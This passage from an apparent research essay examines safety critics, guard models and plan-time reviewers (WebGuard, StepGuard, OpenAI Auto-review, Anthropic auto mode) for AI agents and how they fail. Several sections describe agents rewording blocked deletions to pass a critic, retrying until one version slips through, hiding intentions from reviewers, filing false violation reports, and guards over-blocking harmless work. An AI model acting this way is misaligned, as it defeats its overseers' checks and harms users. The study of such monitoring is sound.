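These critics come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) wanted robots to learn new tasks without falling over or dropping things. They argue that the conditions that lead to a fall are hard to specify in advance, but a fall is easy to detect. So they let simulated robots fail in a practice environment and trained a "safety critic" to predict the failures from what came before.

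Let *I*(*s*) be 1 if the state *s* is a failure and 0 if it is not. The score for taking action *a* in state *s* should satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*))·*γ*·E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the agent's next action and E is the average over what might happen. The discount *γ* is a number below 1 that makes distant failures count for less. A failed state scores 1, and any other score is a discounted average of the scores one step later, so training gradually passes the warning back to the actions that led to the failure. With *γ* = 0.9, an action that makes failure certain two steps later scores 0.81, and one that makes it 50% likely scores 0.405. The agent may take only actions that score no more than a threshold *ε*.

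The discount can hide delayed dangers. If *γ* is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.1, the critic allows an action that makes failure certain 22 steps later. For example, deleting the company's exports might do no visible harm until the yearly audit.

The critic's score for an action also depends on what the agent does next. Early in training, a robot moves almost at random, so even a cautious step is often followed by a fall, and a critic trained on those records would rate the step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this by training the critic on the behaviour of an agent that the critic was already restraining.

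The score averages over many runs, so it measures the risk of an action rather than the outcome of a single run. This suits a norm about conduct. But the score corresponds only to *P* in Hand's formula. It counts every failure equally, and the burden of a precaution matters only through the separate reward the robot gets for doing its task.

### Guard models for language agents

Critics for language agents are often called guard models. Developers mostly train them on actions that a person or another model has labelled, because a company would not let an agent delete real archives, for example, thousands of times to observe the results.

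Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, trained a model to predict how risky an agent's actions on a website are. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for every action that changes something. The dataset has 4,939 actions from 193 websites, each labelled safe, low risk or high risk. Adding an item to a shopping cart is low risk because the user can undo it, while sending an email, deleting an account and booking a test drive are high risk. The model, a small open one called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predicts the label from a screenshot, the element the agent wants to click and written definitions of the three labels.

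Before training, the model got between 27% and 43% of the labels right, depending on the type of website. Training roughly doubled or tripled its accuracy.

| Actions in the test | Labels correct | High-risk actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar websites | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Social and entertainment websites, with none in training | 75.2% | 66.8% |

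Without special training, OpenAI's o3, a much more capable general model of the time, caught only 26% to 51% of the high-risk actions. WebGuard considers catching even 95% too low, since one risky action in 20 would still get through.

The labels describe what is at stake in an action, and a high-risk action can be prudent. Sending an email, for example, is labeled high risk even if the user dictated every word. The system therefore pauses the agent when the label reaches a level the user has chosen, and the user judges whether to approve, reject or change the action.

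Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a guard model to give the whole verdict on each tool call before it runs. They used a language model to invent a task with a hidden danger, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, and to simulate an agent working on it until the agent did something unsafe. The language model then wrote two other continuations from that step, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finishes the task safely. It also wrote a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

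StepGuard correctly judged 95.7% of the tool calls in one test and 73.8% in another based on openly malicious requests. When it checked an agent's calls in two simulated environments, it reduced successful attacks by 77%, and the agent's success at legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. In a third environment, it prevented most of the harm, but the agent's completion of harmless tasks fell from 71% to 53%.

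The researchers also read all 575 of StepGuard's mistakes on recorded cases. Of the 307 false denials, 134 were harmless uses of a sensitive tool, and in another 79 the agent had met something suspicious and dealt with it safely. The 268 missed dangers had more varied causes, including undetected malicious intent, unauthorised actions and harm that built up over several steps.

### From written principles to weights

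Developers can also state a norm in words and have a model produce the labels from it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI, for which they wrote a short list of principles. One principle, close to a reasonable-person standard, was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

In the first stage, a model answered provocative requests, criticised its answers using a principle chosen at random and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, it produced pairs of answers, and a model judged which one fitted a principle better. The researchers used these judgments to train a preference model, a critic that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the answering model to score higher. People still supplied the labels for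 helpfulness, but none for harmlessness. The finished model could follow the principles without having them in its prompt.

This is compiling in Kaplow's sense, but it is done through examples. A legislature that replaces "drive carefully" with a speed limit of 55 has to decide what the phrase means. *WebGuard*'s definition of "high risk" leaves open which consequences count as "significant". The annotators decided this case by case for thousands of buttons and links, and training produced a function that extends their decisions to other buttons and links.

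Critics differ in how much they reason about each case when it arises. The WebGuard model produces a label immediately, while StepGuard first writes four to seven sentences about the evidence, the purpose of the action and its consequences. This brings StepGuard closer to plan-time review, although neither critic searches the server for a backup.

Training can take little computing time once the examples exist. StepGuard needed about eight hours of processor time in total, divided among four chips. Producing the examples took more effort, since only 31% of the sets of recordings in one reported batch passed the quality checks. If a critic like this judged deletions as well as a careful engineer would, the argument from cost would give little reason to wait for each case to arise. Nor would McDowell's view that virtue can't be codified, since a critic learns from instances, as McDowell's pupil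 does.

### People and models on negligence

General language models may already have learned something about prudence, because the text they train on contains many examples of people judging each other's conduct. Arbel (2025) tested this in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* with three sets of randomised comparisons between people and models, covering more than 10,000 simulated judgments.

The first repeated an earlier experiment by Jaeger, in which people read about four accidents that happened after somebody skipped a precaution. The stories varied in whether the precaution was common and whether it was cheap. Each participant's verdict and confidence were combined into a negligence score on a 21-point scale. Arbel gave the same stories to twelve models and had each model answer as 117 invented Americans with different ages, incomes and politics.

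Both people and models judged the defendant more harshly when most others took the precaution. The precaution's cost made no statistically significant difference to either, although economic accounts of negligence treat cost as central. In Jaeger's later experiments, however, participants who had figures for the burden, probability and harm did respond to how those figures compared. The models may therefore have matched people on a result that depends on how the stories are told.

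The models also gave a different weight to whether a precaution was common. People raised their scores by an average of five points when it was, and the closest model raised its scores by 2.6. Without the invented characters, the closest model reached 4.6. Arbel emphasizes the direction of the effect more than its size. For a critic the size matters too, because it can determine whether an action scores high enough to be blocked. Suppose a company blocks anything scoring above 12, and leaving out an unusual precaution scores 8. If the precaution were common, people would score the omission at 13 and block it, while the model would score it at 10.6 and allow it.

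In the second comparison, about a hidden charge in a contract, some models came close to ordinary people's views and others were closer to lawyers'. The third concerned a subtle pattern in how people think about consent and deception, which only a minority of nine models reproduced. The choice of model can therefore change the norm a company enforces.

A critic that agrees more closely with ordinary people is not necessarily prudent. If it relies heavily on common practice, it would accept an agent skipping a backup test that most engineers also skip. Hand held that common prudence is never the measure of reasonable prudence.

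### When danger is rare

Even an accurate critic produces mostly false denials if imprudent actions are rare. Let *π* be the share of proposed actions that are imprudent, *r* the share of those that the critic blocks, and *f* the share of prudent actions that it blocks by mistake. The share of denials that are correct is

*π*·*r* / (*π*·*r* + (1 − *π*)·*f*).

Suppose the company's agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are imprudent, and its critic correctly classifies 99% of the imprudent actions and 99% of the prudent ones. It blocks 99 imprudent actions and 999 prudent ones, so about ten in every eleven actions it blocks are prudent. For half of the blocked actions to be imprudent, the critic could mistakenly block only about one prudent action in 1,000.

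StepGuard reports that, in one comparison of training methods, the version with the highest overall accuracy correctly classified 86.4% of unsafe actions and 78.4% of safe ones. At those rates, the critic would stop 86 of the 100 imprudent actions and about 21,600 prudent ones, or about 250 prudent actions for every imprudent one.

That could still be worthwhile. The next table shows the average cost per 100,000 actions, using the earlier figures of $20,000 for a missed danger and $8 for a false denial.

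| Imprudent actions | Allow everything | Use the critic | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000,000 | $445,000 | $799,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $176,000 | $800,000 |

The critic saves a great deal of money if one action in 1,000 is imprudent, breaks even at about one in 10,000, and costs more than it saves if imprudent actions are any rarer. These results assume that an engineer gives the 21,600th request as much attention as the first.

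The test cases were also harder than an agent's ordinary work. Most of an agent's actions on a server are as harmless as listing a directory, and a guard would rarely block those by mistake. Completed tasks fell only slightly in two of the simulated environments, which suggests that StepGuard's everyday rate of false denials is well below 21.6%. A company would have to measure that rate on its own logs, but these may contain too few imprudent actions to estimate how many the critic misses.

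### Unfamiliar situations

The WebGuard model caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites in familiar fields, but only 67% in fields missing from its training. A critic for phone apps had a similar problem. Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained a model on about 11,000 examples to judge whether an agent's next tap would help carry out the user's instruction. It was right 69% of the time when the instructions were new and 59% when the apps were new. In new apps, training improved its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

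The training method can leave a critic with few examples of ordinary actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses robots whose critic learns alongside a very cautious policy. That policy may never pick up a bag, so the critic has few examples of a robot dragging one along a table. But the robot will propose such actions once it has a task to do. Similarly, a critic trained on the logs of careful engineers could have few examples of anyone deleting the only copy of some data.

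Hostile text can also lead critics to misjudge calls. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-4o caught 96% of harmful tool calls in a test where the user asked for the harm, but 60% in another where the harmful instruction was hidden in material the agent had read. Several guards made the opposite mistake and blocked harmless calls because suspicious text was nearby.

Other evidence is more encouraging. StepGuard tested a version of its model trained on only two of eight sources of danger, malicious users and hidden instructions. Its accuracy on cases from the other six sources was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the untrained model. However, all eight sources came from the same benchmark, so this was an easier test than a new kind of workplace would be.

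One remedy is to train the critic to overestimate danger where it has little experience. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that raises the danger scores of actions the agent is currently likely to choose and lowers those of actions already in its recorded data. An action that the agent is likely to choose but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher score. If the critic rejects an action, the agent draws up to 100 others and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest score. In simulated robot tasks, this reduced catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, but it could not eliminate them because the critic has to learn from failures. *Recovery RL* (2020) responds to a high score by handing control to a second policy trained to return the robot to safety.

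Another remedy is to train several critics and look at where they disagree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines the critics' estimates, giving most weight to the pessimistic ones. If five critics put the risk of an action at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the plain average is 10%, but the worst two average 22.5%. A threshold of 15% would block the action only if it were applied to the worst two. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that avoids any area where the filter's model of the world is uncertain, and relaxes the filter as the agent safely collects more data. On two simulated tasks, this led to about a hundredth as many failures as established methods.

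These remedies work only when the critics' outputs show uncertainty. Five critics trained on the same records may all confidently approve deleting the exports, because none of the records involved an audit.

### Labels, facts and reasons

A critic can only reproduce the view of prudence in its labels. The same language model wrote StepGuard's step-by-step labels and graded the finished examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the data may carry its biases. The labels also go out of date because, as Arbel points out, a model's values stay fixed when training ends, while people's continue to change. A lawsuit, for example, might change the company's view of old archives in an afternoon.

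A critic's accuracy also depends on which wrong actions it is trained on. *GAIA* (2026) objects to training critics on artificial errors, such as clicks at random places on the screen, because real agents make different mistakes. Wanyan and colleagues trained their critic on wrong actions that an actual model had proposed. When they replaced these with random ones, the critic's accuracy on new instructions fell from 69% to 50%. A company could therefore train a critic on its own agents' mistakes, labelled by its own engineers.

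Better labels don't give a critic facts that are missing from its input, and the minimum number of errors derived earlier applies to critics as well as to rules. The phone critic gets the current screen, the instruction and the previous steps. If the critic on the company's server got only equivalent inputs, it could not tell an abandoned directory from an archive that the auditors need. Developers can give it more information, but somebody has to decide what information to fetch.

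The WebGuard model also gives no reasons, because its training data contained none. An engineer whose deletion it blocks cannot tell whether it detected a real danger or reacted to the word "delete". Other critics give explanations, but these may not be what produced the verdict. StepGuard was trained on explanations written by a language model that already had the correct labels. Wanyan and colleagues avoided this by hiding the correct answer from the model that wrote the reasoning and keeping only reasoning that reached that answer. Their critic also suggests a better action. With its help, an agent completed 27.6% of a set of phone tasks, up from 22.4%. Reasoning takes time, however, and *GAIA* cites this delay as a drawback of critics that reason at every step.

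### Agents that learn to pass

An agent trained to score well with a critic may learn to raise its score without becoming more careful. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against their preference model made answers overly harsh or filled them with stock reassurances, such as telling users they were valued and cared for. The preference model scored these answers highly, although nobody had wanted them.

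The same pressure can be useful. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with the safety filter already in place, so they learn to do the task in ways that rarely trigger it. An agent trained this way on the company's server might learn to test a backup before proposing a deletion. It might also learn to describe the exports as temporary files, if that tends to get deletions past the critic.

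Even without any training, repeated attempts create a weaker version of the problem. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a critic that lets an agent propose up to three alternatives after a rejection. Suppose an agent proposes four versions of the same dangerous action and the critic misses 13.6% of such actions. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one version gets through. The chance is lower if the critic tends to give similar versions the same verdict.

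Developers can keep retraining the critic on the agent's latest behaviour, as Srinivasan and colleagues did during their practice phase. Developers can also judge an agent on its record. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied a different kind of check, in which agents report each other's violations. Some agents exploited it with false reports, although nobody had trained them to. Tracking each agent's reliability over time, with growing penalties for repeated abuse, made the system harder to exploit. The company could count how often an agent rewords a blocked deletion until it passes, and send that agent's next proposal to an engineer.

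## Review of the plan before it runs

In plan-time review, the company gives a second model the job an engineer would do when checking a suspicious deletion. Beyond scoring the deletion, this job can include finding out why the agent plans to delete the directory, looking at what is in it and considering whether another step would free the space.

### How a review works

The agent first states what it intends to do, either as a plan in ordinary language or as the exact command. The program holds the command back and sends it to the reviewer with the user's request, a record of what has happened so far, facts about the environment and the norm. The reviewer is usually a separate copy of a language model with its own instructions. It works out what the action would do, compares that with the user's request and what the norm requires, and may look up missing facts. It then allows the action,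 denies it with reasons or refers it to a person. After a denial, the agent can propose something safer.

The review has to finish before the program runs. *APEX-Harm* (2026) describes a test in which a user told Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared program. The model issued two commands together, one to run the program and one to inspect its code, so its warning came after the program had run.

AI safety researchers were proposing this kind of review by 2023, soon after programs such as AutoGPT began running language models in a loop to pursue goals. They wanted a fresh copy of the model, uninvolved in making the plan, to consider how the plan might fail and what its worst side effects could be. Developers would have a commercial reason to build such a reviewer, since it could also catch plans that wouldn't work. A harmful plan would have to get past other copies of the model that had not helped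 write it. Later proposals extended review to changes in an agent's goals and memory, and called for more effort on more important decisions.

The early proposals acknowledged two weaknesses. A reviewer built from the same language model as the agent is likely to share its blind spots. Developers also have a reason to make the reviewer more lenient, because they pay for every review and every needless veto blocks an acceptable plan.

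### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that OpenAI released in April 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in chosen directories and run local commands. Before this release, it had to ask the user for permission to do anything else, such as fetch a web page, and these requests could interrupt a long task every few minutes.

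Trębacz and colleagues argue that these constant requests made users less safe. Some users switched to a mode with no restrictions. Others approved commands without understanding them, because they were tired or lacked the expertise. Haste has the same effect. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

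Users also wrote rules so that Codex would stop asking for approval. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs, so this rule permits most of what the sandbox was there to prevent. These users had tried to compile their own judgment in advance, but their rule allowed Python commands almost regardless of what they did.

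In Auto-review, a separate agent answers Codex's requests for approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, relevant commands with their results, and the exact action proposed, but not Codex's private reasoning. It can run read-only commands to check facts, but rarely does. Its written policy is to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or causing irreversible damage. A company can adapt the policy to its own systems. The reviewer also considers what the user wanted, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

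Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Each of the other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. To limit repeated attempts, the system interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

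Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the researchers tested safety partly on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds what the user intended by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This second figure suggests that the reviewer seldom blocks actions that users would approve, but it is weak evidence of good judgment, because the users who approved those requests may have been the tired ones the reviewer was meant to replace. The data on the 10,000 actions also don't show how many of the seven denials were correct, or whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

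### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic had introduced a similar reviewer, called auto mode, for its coding agent Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example much like the request to free disk space. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

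The reviewer works in two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage reduces false denials from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is about nine of only 52 real cases. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

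In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. Without checking how much that request covered, the reviewer might treat it as consent to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had never mentioned.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom worked on a coding task and received one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

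The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but neither easily explains a gap this large.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect what they were working on.

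### Deciding in advance or at the time

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared setting permissions in advance with judging each action, in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. One group approved or rejected each action, and another left each decision to a reviewing model. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All three groups supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

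The group with standing rules blocked the fewest of these seven actions. Its block rate was 20 percentage points lower than the rate for people who judged every action, and about 15 points lower than the reviewing model's.

This is weak evidence against rules, because participants hardly made any. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the system asked them, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. The study therefore shows that people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance, as one might expect from the thesis, but also that waiting for the case does not make them judge it well.

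### Harmless steps and harmful plans

A reviewer that looks at one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the filename is unremarkable. Only a reviewer who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

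Small risks also add up when the steps are unrelated. If each step in a 50-step task had an independent 1% chance of causing harm, nearly 40% of such tasks would include at least one harmful step. In experiments reported in *G-CARB* (2026), a check that kept the rate of harmful steps within its limit still allowed too much harm over whole tasks.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own, out of concern about catastrophes as large as human extinction. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* consecutive steps only if experience has shown that runs of *T* − 1 steps carry very little risk. The rule is fixed in advance, and applying it requires no knowledge of the agent's surroundings, but it would stop a long, harmless run as readily as a dangerous one.

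Another remedy is to judge each tool call together with all the earlier ones. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a check for scientific research agents in *SciTrace*. It caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that a monitor of single steps had missed.

A reviewer can also judge the whole plan before it starts, much as trust law now judges an investment as part of a portfolio. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 plans for household robots, half of them dangerous only because of how the steps combined. One example is a plan to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove, which can start a fire even though each step is harmless alone. The study compared two methods of review. In one, a model judged each step separately and rejected the plan if any step seemed unsafe. In the other, it read the whole plan at once.

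| Model | Correct when judging single steps | Correct when judging the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard-2B, built to judge single steps | 49% | 55% |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | 58% | 60% |
| PlanGuard-2B | 56% | 67% |

Reading the whole plan helped, most of all for the larger model trained to do so, but that model was still wrong about a third of the plans, compared with half for guessing. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to step-by-step review, because the models judged every step using a picture of the room taken before the robot had done anything. A model considering the napkins therefore saw an unlit burner, while a reviewer that looked again before each step could see that it was lit.

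### Plans that change

A weakness of reviewing the plan at the start is that the agent may not yet know what it will do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between checking the full plan and checking each action. If the full plan is available, a check can reject it before anything irreversible happens. Checking each action works even when the plan develops along the way, but does not cover actions the agent has not yet produced.

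On the company's server, the agent's first plan might be to find large, old directories, confirm that nobody needs them and delete them. A careful engineer would approve this plan. The danger arises only when the agent picks the exports and treats their age as proof that nobody needs them. If the agent had to return for approval after every discovery, it would in effect be submitting each action for review.

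Approving a whole plan works better when the steps are known before the work begins. *Osprey* (2025) presents a system for particle accelerators that writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine.

When work is less predictable, developers can build in more than one review. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) checks a plan for unresolved choices before it runs and asks the user about any that matter. If a tool fails or the agent materially changes its approach, the system checks again before the agent reports its results. This second check can correct a misleading report, but it cannot undo actions such as deleting a file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation for any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside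 the usual scope.

People may also pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably safe but not what the user wanted, so the difference does not directly measure how well people spot danger.

The information shown to the reviewer matters as well as the timing of the review. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

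| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but with 20 volunteers for each display, that extra gain could be due to chance. Neither of the two fullest displays did better than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the shortest description, the volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe actions, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The two groups reviewed different commands, and the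 volunteers had no other work to do, whereas the testers were in the middle of a coding task.

### The exports under review

Suppose the company gives a reviewer permission to read the server's files, job schedules and backup records, and the agent proposes to delete the 400 gigabytes of exports. The reviewer notes that the engineer asked for disk space and never mentioned these files. It searches the schedules for the directory's name and finds it in the job that runs the yearly audit. The backup records list a copy, but nobody has ever tried to restore it. At the rate the disk is filling, the server can run for another nine days. The reviewer denies the deletion, gives these reasons and suggests moving the exports to another disk or asking the team that owns them.

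The reviewer differs from a rule or a critic in that it can choose what to look for after seeing the proposal, rather than using only the kinds of fact that somebody selected beforehand. If a note in the directory mentions a lawsuit, for example, the reviewer can then search for an order to preserve the files. It can also compare the deletion with alternatives that the agent never tried, such as the other disk, which a monitor that sees only the agent's own steps cannot do.

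Existing products do much less of this. Auto-review seldom looks anything up. Anthropic's original design for auto mode did not show the reviewer the results of the agent's commands, so the reviewer would not have known how old the exports were or that an audit needed them. Anthropic had tried including those results and the agent's comments, but the reviewer did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read.

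That version of auto mode might well have blocked the deletion anyway. Its instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and the engineer had not chosen this directory. But the same rule would also block deleting a cache that a program could rebuild in minutes. The reviewer would have applied a presumption about consent without finding out whether the deletion was careful.

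Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code runs, auto mode now shows the reviewer the current state of the project. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic added details such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. These additions better inform its judgment, but people chose them in advance, just as they would choose the conditions in a rule.

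### Cost, blind spots and guarantees

Every review takes computing time and delays the agent. OpenAI runs Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted. Searching for the audit and the untested backup would take longer than reading a single command. Review can still save time overall if it replaces a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

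A reviewer also cannot judge an action it never sees. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 clean-up requests, many of them deliberately ambiguous. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel an old job while similarly named jobs belonged to other people. The agents attempted 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, and 115 of them (81%) went ahead. Of these, 51 never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project directory. Auto mode allows such edits without review because programmers can normally undo them, but some of the files in these tests controlled live jobs and stored data.

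Even among the actions it saw, the reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 that exceeded the user's permission and blocked about a third of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues caution that these results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. Anthropic has also made changes since their tests. The results are still relevant to the company's server, because requests like "free some disk space" are ambiguous in much the same way.

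Some users run agents without a reviewer. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when people gave Codex full access without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary directory by changing the setting for the home directory's location, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

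Reviewers can also be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this type of system to provide firm guarantees. They say Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because it could make a harmless-looking request or act within the sandbox, where the reviewer sees nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this will help only if they read more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

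## Consistent verdicts and the mixing of fixed rules with judgment

Even if a reviewer usually judges deletions well, nobody can look up its decisions beforehand, as they could with a rule list. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger had told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good.

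The law it was applying had not changed between the two decisions. The couple could not have predicted either one, and the first depended on something a stranger had said. This illustrates the main objection to judging actions case by case, which is that the verdicts are unpredictable, hard to audit and open to manipulation. Lawyers have long made the same complaint about vague laws.

### Fair notice

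Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts will not enforce a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. The doctrine requires laws to give people fair notice and stops police and prosecutors from using a vague law against whomever they like. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed limit was later struck down for the same reason.

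Negligence has survived the vagueness doctrine, which courts apply less strictly to civil law, although "do nothing careless" might seem no clearer than "do nothing annoying," which is too vague to enforce. Even in a 1913 criminal case, Holmes wrote that the law is full of instances where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) bears more directly on the thesis. A federal statute gave longer sentences to certain offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, a category that included any crime posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and assess its risk, rather than the risk of what the defendant had done. The Supreme Court held that this was too vague, but said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk"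 to real conduct. On this view, a standard of risk can be harder to apply to a typical case than to an actual one. A company that tries to decide how dangerous deletions are in general has a similar difficulty.

The vagueness doctrine protects people from punishment for something they could not have known was forbidden. When a reviewer denies an agent's request to delete something, the agent loses only a few seconds and learns the answer before acting. In 1982 the Supreme Court observed that a business has less reason to complain about a vague regulation if it can ask the authorities what the regulation means. Plan-time review gives an agent that opportunity with every action it submits.

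Users are in a worse position, because they may have to answer for what the agent does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. An agent built by another company may also accept risks that its user would not, and the user cannot easily discover this. Regulators have generally assumed that whoever is responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks. With agents, the necessary knowledge may be divided between the developer, who knows how the model tends to fail, and the user, who knows how it will be used. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but take more account of what each company in the chain knew and could have prevented.

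A clearly worded norm does not give such a user enough notice, because she may understand "act as a careful engineer would" and still not know how this reviewer interprets it. She would learn more from a record of its decisions on a few hundred deletions like hers. The team that owns the exports also needs notice, and it may not know that an agent is working on the server.

### Five judges and 56 rules

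A study by He and colleagues measured how far language models disagree about what a norm requires. They took 56 principles from an earlier constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule for a single answer, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models then judged whether answers from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and AI models, complied with these rules.

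The measure of disagreement is entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give the verdict *y*, the entropy for one conversation is

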